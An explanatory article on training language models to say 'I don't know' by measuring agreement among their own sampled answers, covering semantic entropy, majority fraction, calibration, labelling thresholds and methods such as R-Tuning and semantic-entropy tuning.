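# Training language models to say "I don't know" from agreement among their own samples

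## Why would a model's own samples tell it when to say "I don't know"?

Abstention means declining to answer a question, for example by replying "I don't know". A language model is a program that continues text, and without special training it will usually continue a question with an answer, whether or not it has a good one. Researchers can train it to abstain by showing it many questions paired with the reply "I don't know". These questions are hard to pick because they should be the ones that this particular model would get wrong. One way to pick them without an answer key is to ask the model each question several times and check whether its answers agree.

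### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. As *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and what it has written so far. It then draws the next token at random from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge at any token and end in different answers.

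Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the token's probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T=1$, the model samples each token according to its own probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between those probabilities. For example, a token twice as likely as its rival at temperature 1 is 1,024 times as likely at temperature 0.1. Close to zero, the model gives practically the same answer every time, so agreement among answers sampled there carries no information. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) and *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) both take one answer at temperature 0.1 as the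 model's standard answer, and ten more at temperature 1 to see how much the answers vary.

### Why training on answers teaches guessing

A base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards. It uses pairs of a question and a target reply, and adjusts the model's weights to make the target more probable. For a reply of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$ to a question $q$, training minimises

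$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i \mid q, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

This loss treats questions the same whether the model learned the answer in pretraining or never saw it. If the model learned the answer, fine-tuning strengthens an existing association. If it never saw the answer, there is little to strengthen, but the loss still falls if the model learns what kind of answer fits the question, such as a date for a birthday or a city for a birthplace. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training models to refuse, concludes that fine-tuning on correct answers inadvertently teaches a model to guess.

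Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesised in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a fine-tuned model falls back on a "blind guess" when a question is unfamiliar. The blind guess is the single distribution of replies, identical for every question, that minimises total loss over the unfamiliar training examples. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, making the target answer to unfamiliar questions B half the time and C the other half. As test questions grew less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

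The same team then built three training sets from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with free-form answers. After training on correct answers alone, the model gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. After training with "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, it said "I don't know" more often instead. The third set had as many "I don't know" replies but assigned them without regard to familiarity, and the model trained on it abstained no more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. To teach a model when to abstain, the training data therefore has to pair "I don't know" with the right questions.

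Scoring can encourage guessing, as answer-only training does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p$ points on average, and abstaining scores zero, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Kang and colleagues saw the effect in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards rather than target replies. Their model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

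### Two ways to choose the questions

Which questions are unfamiliar depends on the model. A model with 7 billion parameters may fail on a question that a larger one answers easily, so no dataset can come with the right "I don't know" labels for every model, and they must be worked out for each one.

The obvious way to sort questions into those a model knows and those it doesn't is to compare its answers with gold answers, the reference answers supplied by a dataset or a person. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer every training question once. They put a question in the known set if the model's answer matched the gold answer, and in the unknown set otherwise. This method is simple, but gold answers can be expensive or hard to get. Tjandra and colleagues add that gold answers come from outside the model and may be noisy, which makes them a doubtful guide to what the model itself can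 do.

The alternative is a reference-free label, which researchers compute from the model's own outputs. They sample several answers to a question, sort them into semantic clusters (groups of answers that mean the same thing), and check whether one cluster dominates. If one does, the training target for that question is still an answer. If the answers are spread across clusters, the target becomes "I don't know".

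Suppose someone asks a model three times for the capital of France and gets Paris each time, then asks three times where a little-known engraver was born and gets Naples, Rome and Berlin. Even a reader who has never heard of the engraver can tell that at least two of those answers are wrong and that the third is doubtful. In a real case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

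The method assumes that a model's samples agree when it knows the answer and vary when it doesn't. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) stated this assumption early, but used it to detect falsehoods rather than to train a model. It compares the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi is famous and probably appears many times in the training text, so the probability is concentrated on "footballer". For John Smith the distribution is likely to be flat, so each sample may be different. "Knowing" an answer here means only that pretraining has concentrated the probability on it and that it is true.

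### Does repetition track truth?

Nothing guarantees the second half of that definition, because probability can concentrate on a false answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the best argument that it usually does not, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They examine whether the majority fraction, the share of samples in the largest semantic cluster, matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, the majority answer is right for 70% of the questions with a majority fraction of 70%.

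Nakkiran and colleagues base their argument on the pretraining loss. Suppose that, on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree in meaning, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by shifting a little probability away from the majority answer on those questions. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict, before writing its first token, how its answers will divide among meanings. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. It is still a conjecture, supported by partial proofs, that pretraining reaches this point.

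The experiments support the conjecture, within limits. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with 50 samples per question, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, meaning that their samples agreed more often than the majority answer was right. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, is one cause. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated, while the version that then went through direct preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated. This matters for abstention training because people often want to train a model that already follows instructions. Tjandra and colleagues,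 for example, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the sort of model for which the theory does not predict good calibration.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes asking a model the same question 100 times and comparing how often an answer recurs with how often it is correct. According to the news site The Decoder, answers that recurred more often were more likely to be correct, but the models remained overconfident.

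### Four kinds of question

Questions fall into four groups, depending on whether the model's samples agree and whether its standard answer, the one it gives at low temperature, is right or wrong. The examples are invented.

| Cell | Three samples | Correct answer | Label from the gold answer | Label from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | Paris, Paris, Paris | Paris | answer | answer |
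| Consistent and wrong | Sydney, Sydney, Sydney | Canberra | "I don't know" | answer |
| Scattered and wrong | Naples, Rome, Berlin | Trieste | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Scattered but mostly right | Oslo, Bergen, Oslo | Oslo | answer | "I don't know" |

The two sources agree on Paris and the engraver but disagree on Sydney and Oslo. Those two disagreements illustrate the two kinds of label noise, meaning labels that are wrong for their purpose. *SAC3* (2023), a paper on detecting false statements, gives examples of both and calls agreement among samples "neither necessary nor sufficient" for truth.

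The Sydney case is the more dangerous. Because the samples agree, the question is labelled "answer", and if the training target is the model's own standard answer, as it is for Tjandra and colleagues, fine-tuning then reinforces the mistake. Drawing more samples does not help, since they all give Sydney. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address such errors. It targets what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might correctly name one variant of the KRAS protein on one run and name a different variant on the next. A common misconception learned from the training text has another cause and does not make the answers vary in this way. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains against this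 problem with rewards that use gold answers to discourage agreement on wrong answers, but agreement was attractive because it did not need gold answers.

The Oslo case does less harm per question, but it can be common. Nakkiran and colleagues found it when base models reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The most frequent final answer was almost always correct, but often only by a weak plurality. Requiring strong agreement would turn many of those problems into "I don't know" examples.

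Gold labels can also go wrong in this cell. If the labeller checks a single answer sampled at temperature 1, that answer may be Bergen, and a question the model usually answers correctly gets labelled "I don't know". Checking a low-temperature answer makes this less likely.

### Measuring the result

A made-up example shows the effect of noise in the agreement labels. Out of 1,000 questions, the model's samples are consistent and right on 500, consistent and wrong on 150, scattered and wrong on 250, and scattered but mostly right on 100. Before any abstention training, the model answers every question and gets 600 right. Now suppose it learns the agreement labels perfectly and its answers do not otherwise change.

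Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, here 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. Accuracy on answered questions rises from 60% to 77%, since 500 of the 650 answers are right. Over-abstention means declining questions the model would have answered correctly, which happens with 100 of the 600 questions it originally got right. If the model learned gold labels just as perfectly, it would have 60% coverage, 100% accuracy and no over-abstention, but no real model learns either set of labels this well.

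Accuracy on answered questions misleads when it stands alone. Tjandra and colleagues imagine one model that answers all 2,500 questions in a dataset with 70% accuracy and another that answers ten of them, also with 70% accuracy. By that measure the two are equal, though the second is nearly useless. Their remedy is the accuracy-engagement distance, "engagement" being their word for coverage. For a dataset of $D$ questions, of which the model answers $C$ correctly and $I$ incorrectly, it is

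$$\sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}.$$

A model that answers everything correctly scores 0, and one that answers everything incorrectly scores 1. The model that answers all 2,500 questions gets 0.30, and the one that answers ten gets 0.71.

AUROC measures how well the agreement score separates wrong answers from right ones, before anyone sets a threshold or trains a model on it. It is the chance that the samples scatter more on a random question the model gets wrong than on a random question it gets right, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the invented example, AUROC is 0.73. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model for semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution of answers after grouping them by meaning.

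An average like that can hide a bad failure. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a hard set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each. Xia and colleagues tried a range of uncertainty scores on 2,000 of these questions with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two scores based on agreement in meaning had been among the best on TriviaQA, but on SimpleQA, discarding the questions with the most scattered answers did not make the remaining answers any more accurate. Asking the model directly how confident it was worked better.

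## How is agreement among samples turned into a number?

Measuring agreement among ten samples requires deciding which of them count as the same answer and how to score the rest. The simplest score counts two answers as the same only if they match character for character, while better ones compare meanings.

### Counting identical strings

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a random draw. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ possible outcomes are equally likely.

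Zhang and colleagues applied this formula directly to the text of the answers in R-Tuning-U, a variant of their method that sorts questions without consulting gold answers. They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and took the frequency of each distinct answer as its probability. If the string $u$ appears $c(u)$ times among $M$ samples, the string entropy is

$$H_{\text{string}} = -\sum_{u} \frac{c(u)}{M} \ln \frac{c(u)}{M}.$$

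This works for multiple-choice questions, where the model replies with a letter, but fails when the same answer can be worded in different ways. Suppose five samples read "Paris" and five read "The capital of France is Paris". The string entropy is 0.69, the same as for five samples of "Paris" and five of "Rome". Ten different wordings of the right answer give 2.30, the highest value ten samples can produce, so labelling by this score would turn the question into an "I don't know" example. Standardizing capitals and punctuation helps only a little, since it doesn't match answers like "10 cents" and "$0.10", an example from Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. For this reason, Tjandra and colleagues regard R-Tuning-U as limited to answers of a few words.

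### The majority fraction

The majority fraction is the share of samples that give the most common answer. With ten samples, it runs from 0.1, when all the answers differ, to 1, when they all agree. Xia and colleagues trace it, under the name "sampling repetition", to 2023 work by Cole and others.

The majority fraction is easy to interpret because it estimates how likely the model is to give its most common answer again. When computed over strings, it has the same flaw as string entropy, since ten different wordings of "Paris" would score 0.1. It becomes useful once the samples are grouped into semantic clusters, but it still ignores how the answers outside the largest cluster are distributed.

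### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, clustering them by meaning, and taking the entropy of the clusters.

Clustering requires a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because a specific answer entails a vaguer one. "She was born in Naples" entails "She was born in Italy", but someone born in Italy may have been born in Rome.

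Kuhn and colleagues applied the test with DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter entailment model trained to classify a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They ran each pair of answers in both orders and merged them only if both results were "entailment". Any mistake by this model carries over into the score.

The entailment model also needs the question as input. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, so nothing follows from it. But as replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. Kuhn and colleagues therefore attached the question to each answer before comparing the answers.

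The algorithm takes the samples one at a time. Suppose they are "Paris", "It's Lyon", "The capital is Paris" and "Lyon". "Paris" starts the first cluster. "It's Lyon" doesn't match "Paris", so it starts a second. "The capital is Paris" matches "Paris" and joins the first cluster. "Lyon" doesn't match "Paris" but matches "It's Lyon", so it joins the second. The algorithm needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each cluster, because if two answers both mean the same as a third, they mean the same as each other. Ten samples require at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions.

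The probability of a cluster $C$ is the total probability of all the token sequences $s$ that express its meaning, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those totals:

$$P(C \mid q) = \sum_{s \in C} P(s \mid q), \qquad SE(q) = -\sum_{C} P(C \mid q) \ln P(C \mid q).$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

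### Weighting by likelihood or counting

Nobody can list every sentence a model might write, so these probabilities have to be estimated from the samples. Farquhar and colleagues give two ways to do it in their *Nature* paper.

The likelihood-weighted estimate uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises length. If every token has probability 0.9, a one-token answer has probability 0.9 and a ten-token answer only 0.35. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the answer's $N$ tokens, giving each sample a weight of

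$$w(s) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid q, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

They add up the weights in each cluster, divide by the total so that the results sum to one, and compute the entropy:

$$\hat P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} w(s)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} w(s)}, \qquad SE(q) \approx -\sum_i \hat P(C_i) \ln \hat P(C_i).$$

They concede that averaging over length has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

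The 2023 paper used a different estimate, the plain average of $-\ln P(C_i)$ over the clusters found. This gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. In the Paris and London example, the average is 1.20, far above the true entropy of 0.33. The 2024 formula avoids this by weighting each cluster by its probability.

The discrete estimate ignores token probabilities and counts. If $|C_i|$ of the $M$ samples fall in cluster $C_i$,

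$$SE(q) \approx -\sum_i \frac{|C_i|}{M} \ln \frac{|C_i|}{M}.$$

The discrete estimate has the same form as string entropy, with clusters in place of strings. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose interface hides token probabilities, which is why Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4. It also avoids the problem of answer length, as Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. However, it is coarse, since ten samples can only give cluster probabilities in steps of 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues still found that the two estimates performed similarly, and Tjandra and colleagues chose the discrete one to make their training labels.

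### Ten samples, worked through

The table applies the discrete formula to ten samples. A 7–3 split, for example, gives $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61$.

| Sizes of the clusters | Majority fraction | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7–3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7–1–1–1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5–1–1–1–1–1 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.30 |

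Two questions can have the same majority fraction but different entropies. If ten samples split 7–3 on one question and 7–1–1–1 on another, the majority fraction is 70% for both, but entropy is higher for the second because the three minority samples all give different answers.

The two scores can rank questions in opposite orders. A 5–5 split is less certain than a 7–1–1–1 split by majority fraction (0.5 against 0.7) but more certain by entropy (0.69 against 0.94 nats). A labeller who set the entropy threshold at 0.8 nats would keep the 5–5 question and label the 7–1–1–1 question "I don't know", even though it has a clear favourite. The majority fraction seems the more natural guide to whether the favourite answer is right, at least in a calibrated model, while entropy better describes how widely the answers range.

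The scale also depends on the number of samples. Five different answers out of five give only 1.61, so a threshold chosen for ten samples does not carry over to five. A score of zero means only that the ten sampled answers agreed, and an eleventh might differ.

### How well the score predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and questions about a supplied passage from CoQA. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On the trivia questions it answered correctly, the model's ten samples contained 1.89 different meanings on average, compared with 3.89 on those it got wrong. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, almost as good as semantic entropy, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

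In the broader *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families. They tested each model on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and elementary maths problems. The models had to answer in one complete sentence. Some of the datasets come with source passages, but the researchers left these out because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The researchers then measured how well each score predicted whether a model's low-temperature answer was wrong.

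Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which is computed from the probabilities of token sequences without regard to meaning. The other two baselines used gold answers. One, which scored 0.698, gives the model worked examples with known verdicts, then shows it several of its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true. The other, which scored 0.687, is a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state. This classifier could in principle learn to recognise errors the model repeats every time, which semantic entropy cannot detect. Because semantic entropy still did better, Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors made up a large part of these models' mistakes.

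Newer comparisons are less favorable to semantic entropy. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 scores on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It rated each score by how much the remaining answers improve as the most uncertain ones are discarded, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. On 539 questions with a single correct answer, semantic entropy averaged 0.589, entropy over token sequences without clustering averaged 0.587, and the probability of a single answer averaged 0.580, so grouping by meaning added almost nothing. A likely reason is that one named answer to a quiz question leaves less room for rephrasing than the full-sentence answers Farquhar and colleagues asked for.

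Asking the models to state their confidence scored 0.611 on average, but GPT-4.1 reached 0.855 while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B scored about 0.43. The case for measuring agreement instead of asking is therefore stronger for small models than for large ones.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3, using trivia, grade-school maths and programming problems. Two other agreement scores, Deg and EigV, did best overall. They use graded similarities between pairs of answers instead of sorting answers into all-or-nothing clusters. But in Goloburda and colleagues' test, the same two scores came slightly below semantic entropy, at 0.555 and 0.580. No ranking of agreement scores seems to hold everywhere, and Ou and colleagues found that results depend on the task and on how the model generates its answers. They also found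 lower uncertainty scores in larger models, which is a reason not to reuse one model's threshold on another. All the models in these two comparisons date from 2024 or 2025, so how well the scores work on the strongest models of late 2026 is still an open question.

### Questions with several right answers

All these scores measure how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are correct. Samples that share a mistake get a low score, as with Sydney, and the score can be high even when the model knows the subject. Asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, a model might give ten different animals in ten samples, all of them correct. Semantic entropy would then be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. In general, a model that spreads its probability evenly over $N$ valid answers has a semantic entropy of $\ln N$, however well it knows them.

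*MAQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, shows this dilution. As the number of correct answers grows, the probability of the model's top answer falls, while the combined probability of the correct answers stays about the same.

Goloburda and colleagues measured how much these methods suffer when a question has several right answers. They wrote two versions of each question, one with a single right answer and one that accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The models were about equally accurate on both versions, but semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 to 0.429 on the version with several answers, and all the other methods got worse too. A better formula over the same clusters would not fix this, because five samples naming the Royalists and five naming the Parliamentarians give the same 5–5 split as five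 samples with a right answer and five with the same wrong one. Training on labels from such questions would teach a model to decline questions it can answer correctly.

Differences in precision can have a similar effect. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". Both can be right, but the vaguer answer does not entail the more precise one, so two-way entailment puts them in separate clusters. Longer answers offer more chances for such differences. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of clusters. Discrete semantic entropy is the same for all questions whose samples each fall into their own cluster, so it cannot be used to distinguish between those questions.

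### Ambiguous questions

A question can also have several answers because it can be read in several ways. If someone asks when the war ended, five samples might give 1918 and five 1945. The entropy is 0.69, so labeling by agreement might turn the question into an "I don't know" example, even though the useful reply is to ask which war.

Often, though, a model's samples mostly follow one reading of an ambiguous question, so the ambiguity doesn't show up as disagreement. Goloburda and colleagues removed a key detail from each of their single-answer questions, so that nobody could answer without asking for clarification. The models almost never asked for it, and instead picked an interpretation and answered consistently enough that their uncertainty scores were lower than on ordinary questions they got wrong. When the test mixed these questions with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored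 0.444. Labels based on agreement would mark many of the ambiguous questions "answer" and so train the model to keep guessing what the user meant. *MAQA* provides similar evidence, since AUROC fell less on ambiguous questions than on questions with several right answers.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) reach a harsher conclusion in *The Illusion of Certainty*, finding that current uncertainty scores become nearly random on ambiguous data. Goloburda and colleagues' figures are well above random, so the size of the problem evidently varies with the questions. The problem may also extend beyond specially built test sets. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier survey as saying that uncertainty on TriviaQA comes largely from ambiguity in its questions and answers. TriviaQA is one of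 the datasets on which Tjandra and colleagues trained models to abstain.

Two recent proposals try to separate ambiguity in the question from ignorance in the model. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) varies one thing at a time, such as the phrasing of the question, and computes semantic entropy over the resulting answers. If the answers change with the phrasing, the question itself is a likely cause. The separation is imperfect because an ambiguous question can also make the answers vary when its wording stays fixed. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) predicts errors better by combining uncertainty scores with a signal of how ambiguous the question is. This requires training questions with ambiguity labels. Someone building an abstention dataset could use such labels more simply, by removing ambiguous and many-answer questions before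 sampling. Labelers can judge whether a question has one clear answer without knowing the answer, though this takes some effort.

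## How does disagreement become an "I don't know" training example?

An agreement score affects a model only after someone turns it into training data. The simplest way is to write a target reply for each question and fine-tune the model on these question-reply pairs. Newer methods have the model write its own replies during training and reward those that fit the score.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct ten times for the name of Coca-Cola's fruit juice business. It answered Minute Maid (the correct answer) seven times, Fanta twice and Simply once. This 7–2–1 split has a majority fraction of 0.7 and a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats. An and Xu drew the answers at temperature 0.2 to illustrate their own method, but suppose all the other methods were applied to the same ten answers, to show how they work.

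### R-Tuning and its gold answers

R-Tuning, the 2023 method that compares one reply per question with the gold answer, puts the gold answer in the target whether or not the reply matches. Zhang and colleagues then add a fixed question, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and end with "I am sure" if the model's reply was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. For the juice question, the target always begins with "Minute Maid" and ends with "I am sure" if the model replied Minute Maid, or "I am unsure" if it replied Fanta.

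The trained model first answers the question, then receives the fixed question and completes the sentence "I am". Whoever runs the model can treat "unsure" as an abstention and discard the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the gold answer with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known", when the model had been wrong. They preferred to keep the gold answer, partly because the model could learn from it. But when a model cannot answer a question, the gold answer is the kind of unfamiliar target that taught Kang and colleagues' models to guess. Although the word "unsure" warns the reader, the model is still trained to produce answers it did not know.

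R-Tuning-U, the variant that scores ten samples per question by string entropy, ranks the questions from most to least scattered. The more scattered half gets "I am unsure" and the other half gets "I am sure". The targets in both halves still contain gold answers, so the method as described needs an answer key even though the split does not. Zhang and colleagues list as an advantage that R-Tuning-U does not need gold answers for the uncertain questions. That would be true if "I don't know" replaced the answer in those targets, but the confident half would still need gold answers.

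Mixing the two sources has an odd effect on consistent mistakes. If all ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the training target becomes "Canberra" followed by "I am sure". Fine-tuning on this target corrects the fact but also teaches the model to express certainty on a question it answered wrong in every sample.

### Semantic-entropy tuning

Tjandra and colleagues took the gold answers out of the targets as well. Their procedure for each training question is:

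1. The model gives its standard answer at temperature 0.1 and ten more answers at temperature 1.
2. The sizes of the semantic clusters among those ten give the discrete semantic entropy.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold $\tau$, the target is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target is the standard answer.

They did this for 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, with any supporting passages removed, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the resulting pairs. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

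The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning. Splitting it into two sums makes it easier to see what the model learns. Let $H$ be the questions above the threshold and $K$ the rest, let $d$ be the sentence "I don't know the answer.", and let $a^{(q)}$ be the model's standard answer to question $q$. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{q \in H}\sum_t \log P(d_t \mid q, d_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{q \in K}\sum_t \log P(a^{(q)}_t \mid q, a^{(q)}_{<t}).$$

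The sum over $H$ trains the model to refuse. The sum over $K$ is self-distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on its own answers. This sum is small from the start because the model already gives those answers, but it penalizes a policy of refusing every question. If the training data contained only the questions in $H$, the model could drive its loss to zero by replying "I don't know the answer." to everything.

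Training on a model's own answers rather than gold answers also avoids unfamiliar targets that would teach it to guess, since the model has just produced these answers with little variation. But self-distillation can't correct any mistakes, including the one about Sydney.

The procedure doesn't check that the standard answer belongs to the largest cluster. At temperature 0.1 it usually should, but if ten samples split 5–5 and the question still passes the threshold, the training target is whichever answer the low-temperature sample produced.

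When Tjandra and colleagues used R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U for comparison, they changed the target in these methods, too, to either the model's standard answer or "I don't know the answer." This isolates the effect of the split, which they wanted to study, but removes the gold answers that the original methods trained on. An and Xu describe R-Tuning in the same altered form, while *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) goes back to the gold answer followed by "sure" or "unsure". Results labeled "R-Tuning" therefore come from different kinds of training data in different papers.

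### Choosing the threshold

Whether the juice question becomes an "I don't know" example depends on the cutoff. R-Tuning-U labels the most uncertain 50% of questions "unsure". This needs no gold answers, but the 50% share doesn't depend on how much the model knows. If a model can answer 90% of the questions, then at least 40% of the dataset is questions it gets right but is trained to call "unsure". On an easy dataset, more than half of the questions may have zero entropy, so the ranking must break ties arbitrarily. The juice question, with an entropy of 0.80, would be labelled "unsure" in an easy dataset but "sure" in a hard one.

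A fixed entropy threshold applies the same standard to every question, but it is coarse because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes. Moving the threshold changes nothing until it passes the entropy of one of these splits. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25 in equal steps. The table gives a split below and a split above each threshold.

| Threshold (nats) | Target is the model's answer | Target is "I don't know the answer." |
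|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 9–1 |
| 0.50 | 9–1 | 8–2 |
| 0.75 | 5–5 | 7–2–1 |
| 1.00 | 7–2–1 | 5–3–2 |
| 1.25 | 6–1–1–1–1 | 5–2–1–1–1 |
| 1.50 | 5–1–1–1–1–1 | 2–2–2–2–2 |
| 1.75 | 4–1–1–1–1–1–1 | 3–2–1–1–1–1–1 |
| 2.00 | 3–1–1–1–1–1–1–1 | 2–2–1–1–1–1–1–1 |
| 2.25 | 2–1–1–1–1–1–1–1–1 | Ten different answers |

At a threshold of 0.25, a single dissenting sample makes a question an "I don't know" example. At 2.25, all ten answers must differ, so a model that gave the same answer twice and eight others once each would still train on its standard answer. An 8–2 split has an entropy of 0.5004 nats, just above the 0.50 threshold. The juice question is an "I don't know" example at 0.75 but not at 1.00.

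Tjandra and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model at each of the nine thresholds and kept the one with the lowest accuracy-engagement distance on 500 held-out questions. Computing that metric requires gold answers, because it counts right and wrong answers. So the method as tested needs gold answers to choose the threshold, though not to label the training examples. Still, 500 gold answers is far fewer than 2,000, and none of them is used as a training target. The sweep also complicates the comparison with R-Tuning, which has no threshold to tune. The entropy methods got nine attempts to R-Tuning's one, and their scores on familiar data come from the same 500 questions used to choose the threshold. The tests on other datasets avoid that second problem.

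Someone with no gold answers could assume the model is well calibrated and set the threshold at a majority fraction of 0.5, which would separate questions the model will probably get right from those it will probably get wrong. If the model is actually overconfident, too many wrong answers would pass the threshold.

Developers can also put off the decision until after training. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) replaced the yes-or-no label with the share of 20 sampled answers that agree with the model's most likely answer. The juice question would get roughly 0.7. They trained a model to predict this share from the question alone, by minimising the squared error, then continued training on about 1,000 questions with gold labels so that the prediction tracked accuracy instead of agreement. This achieved about 98% of the performance they got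 from gold labels on all 560,000 training questions. Whoever deploys such a model can set the cut-off and change it later without retraining. But the model only produces a number, so other software has to turn a low number into "I don't know".

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) softens the split differently, by weighting each training example in the loss according to how well the model knows the fact. It adds a special "I don't know" token to the target only when that knowledge score is zero.

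### From labels to rewards

All the fixed labels above describe the model before training. Training changes what the model can answer, so a label may be out of date by the time the model learns from it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to earlier abstention methods in *KARL*, and instead judge each question from answers the model samples during training. This is convenient in reinforcement learning because the model already generates its own replies.

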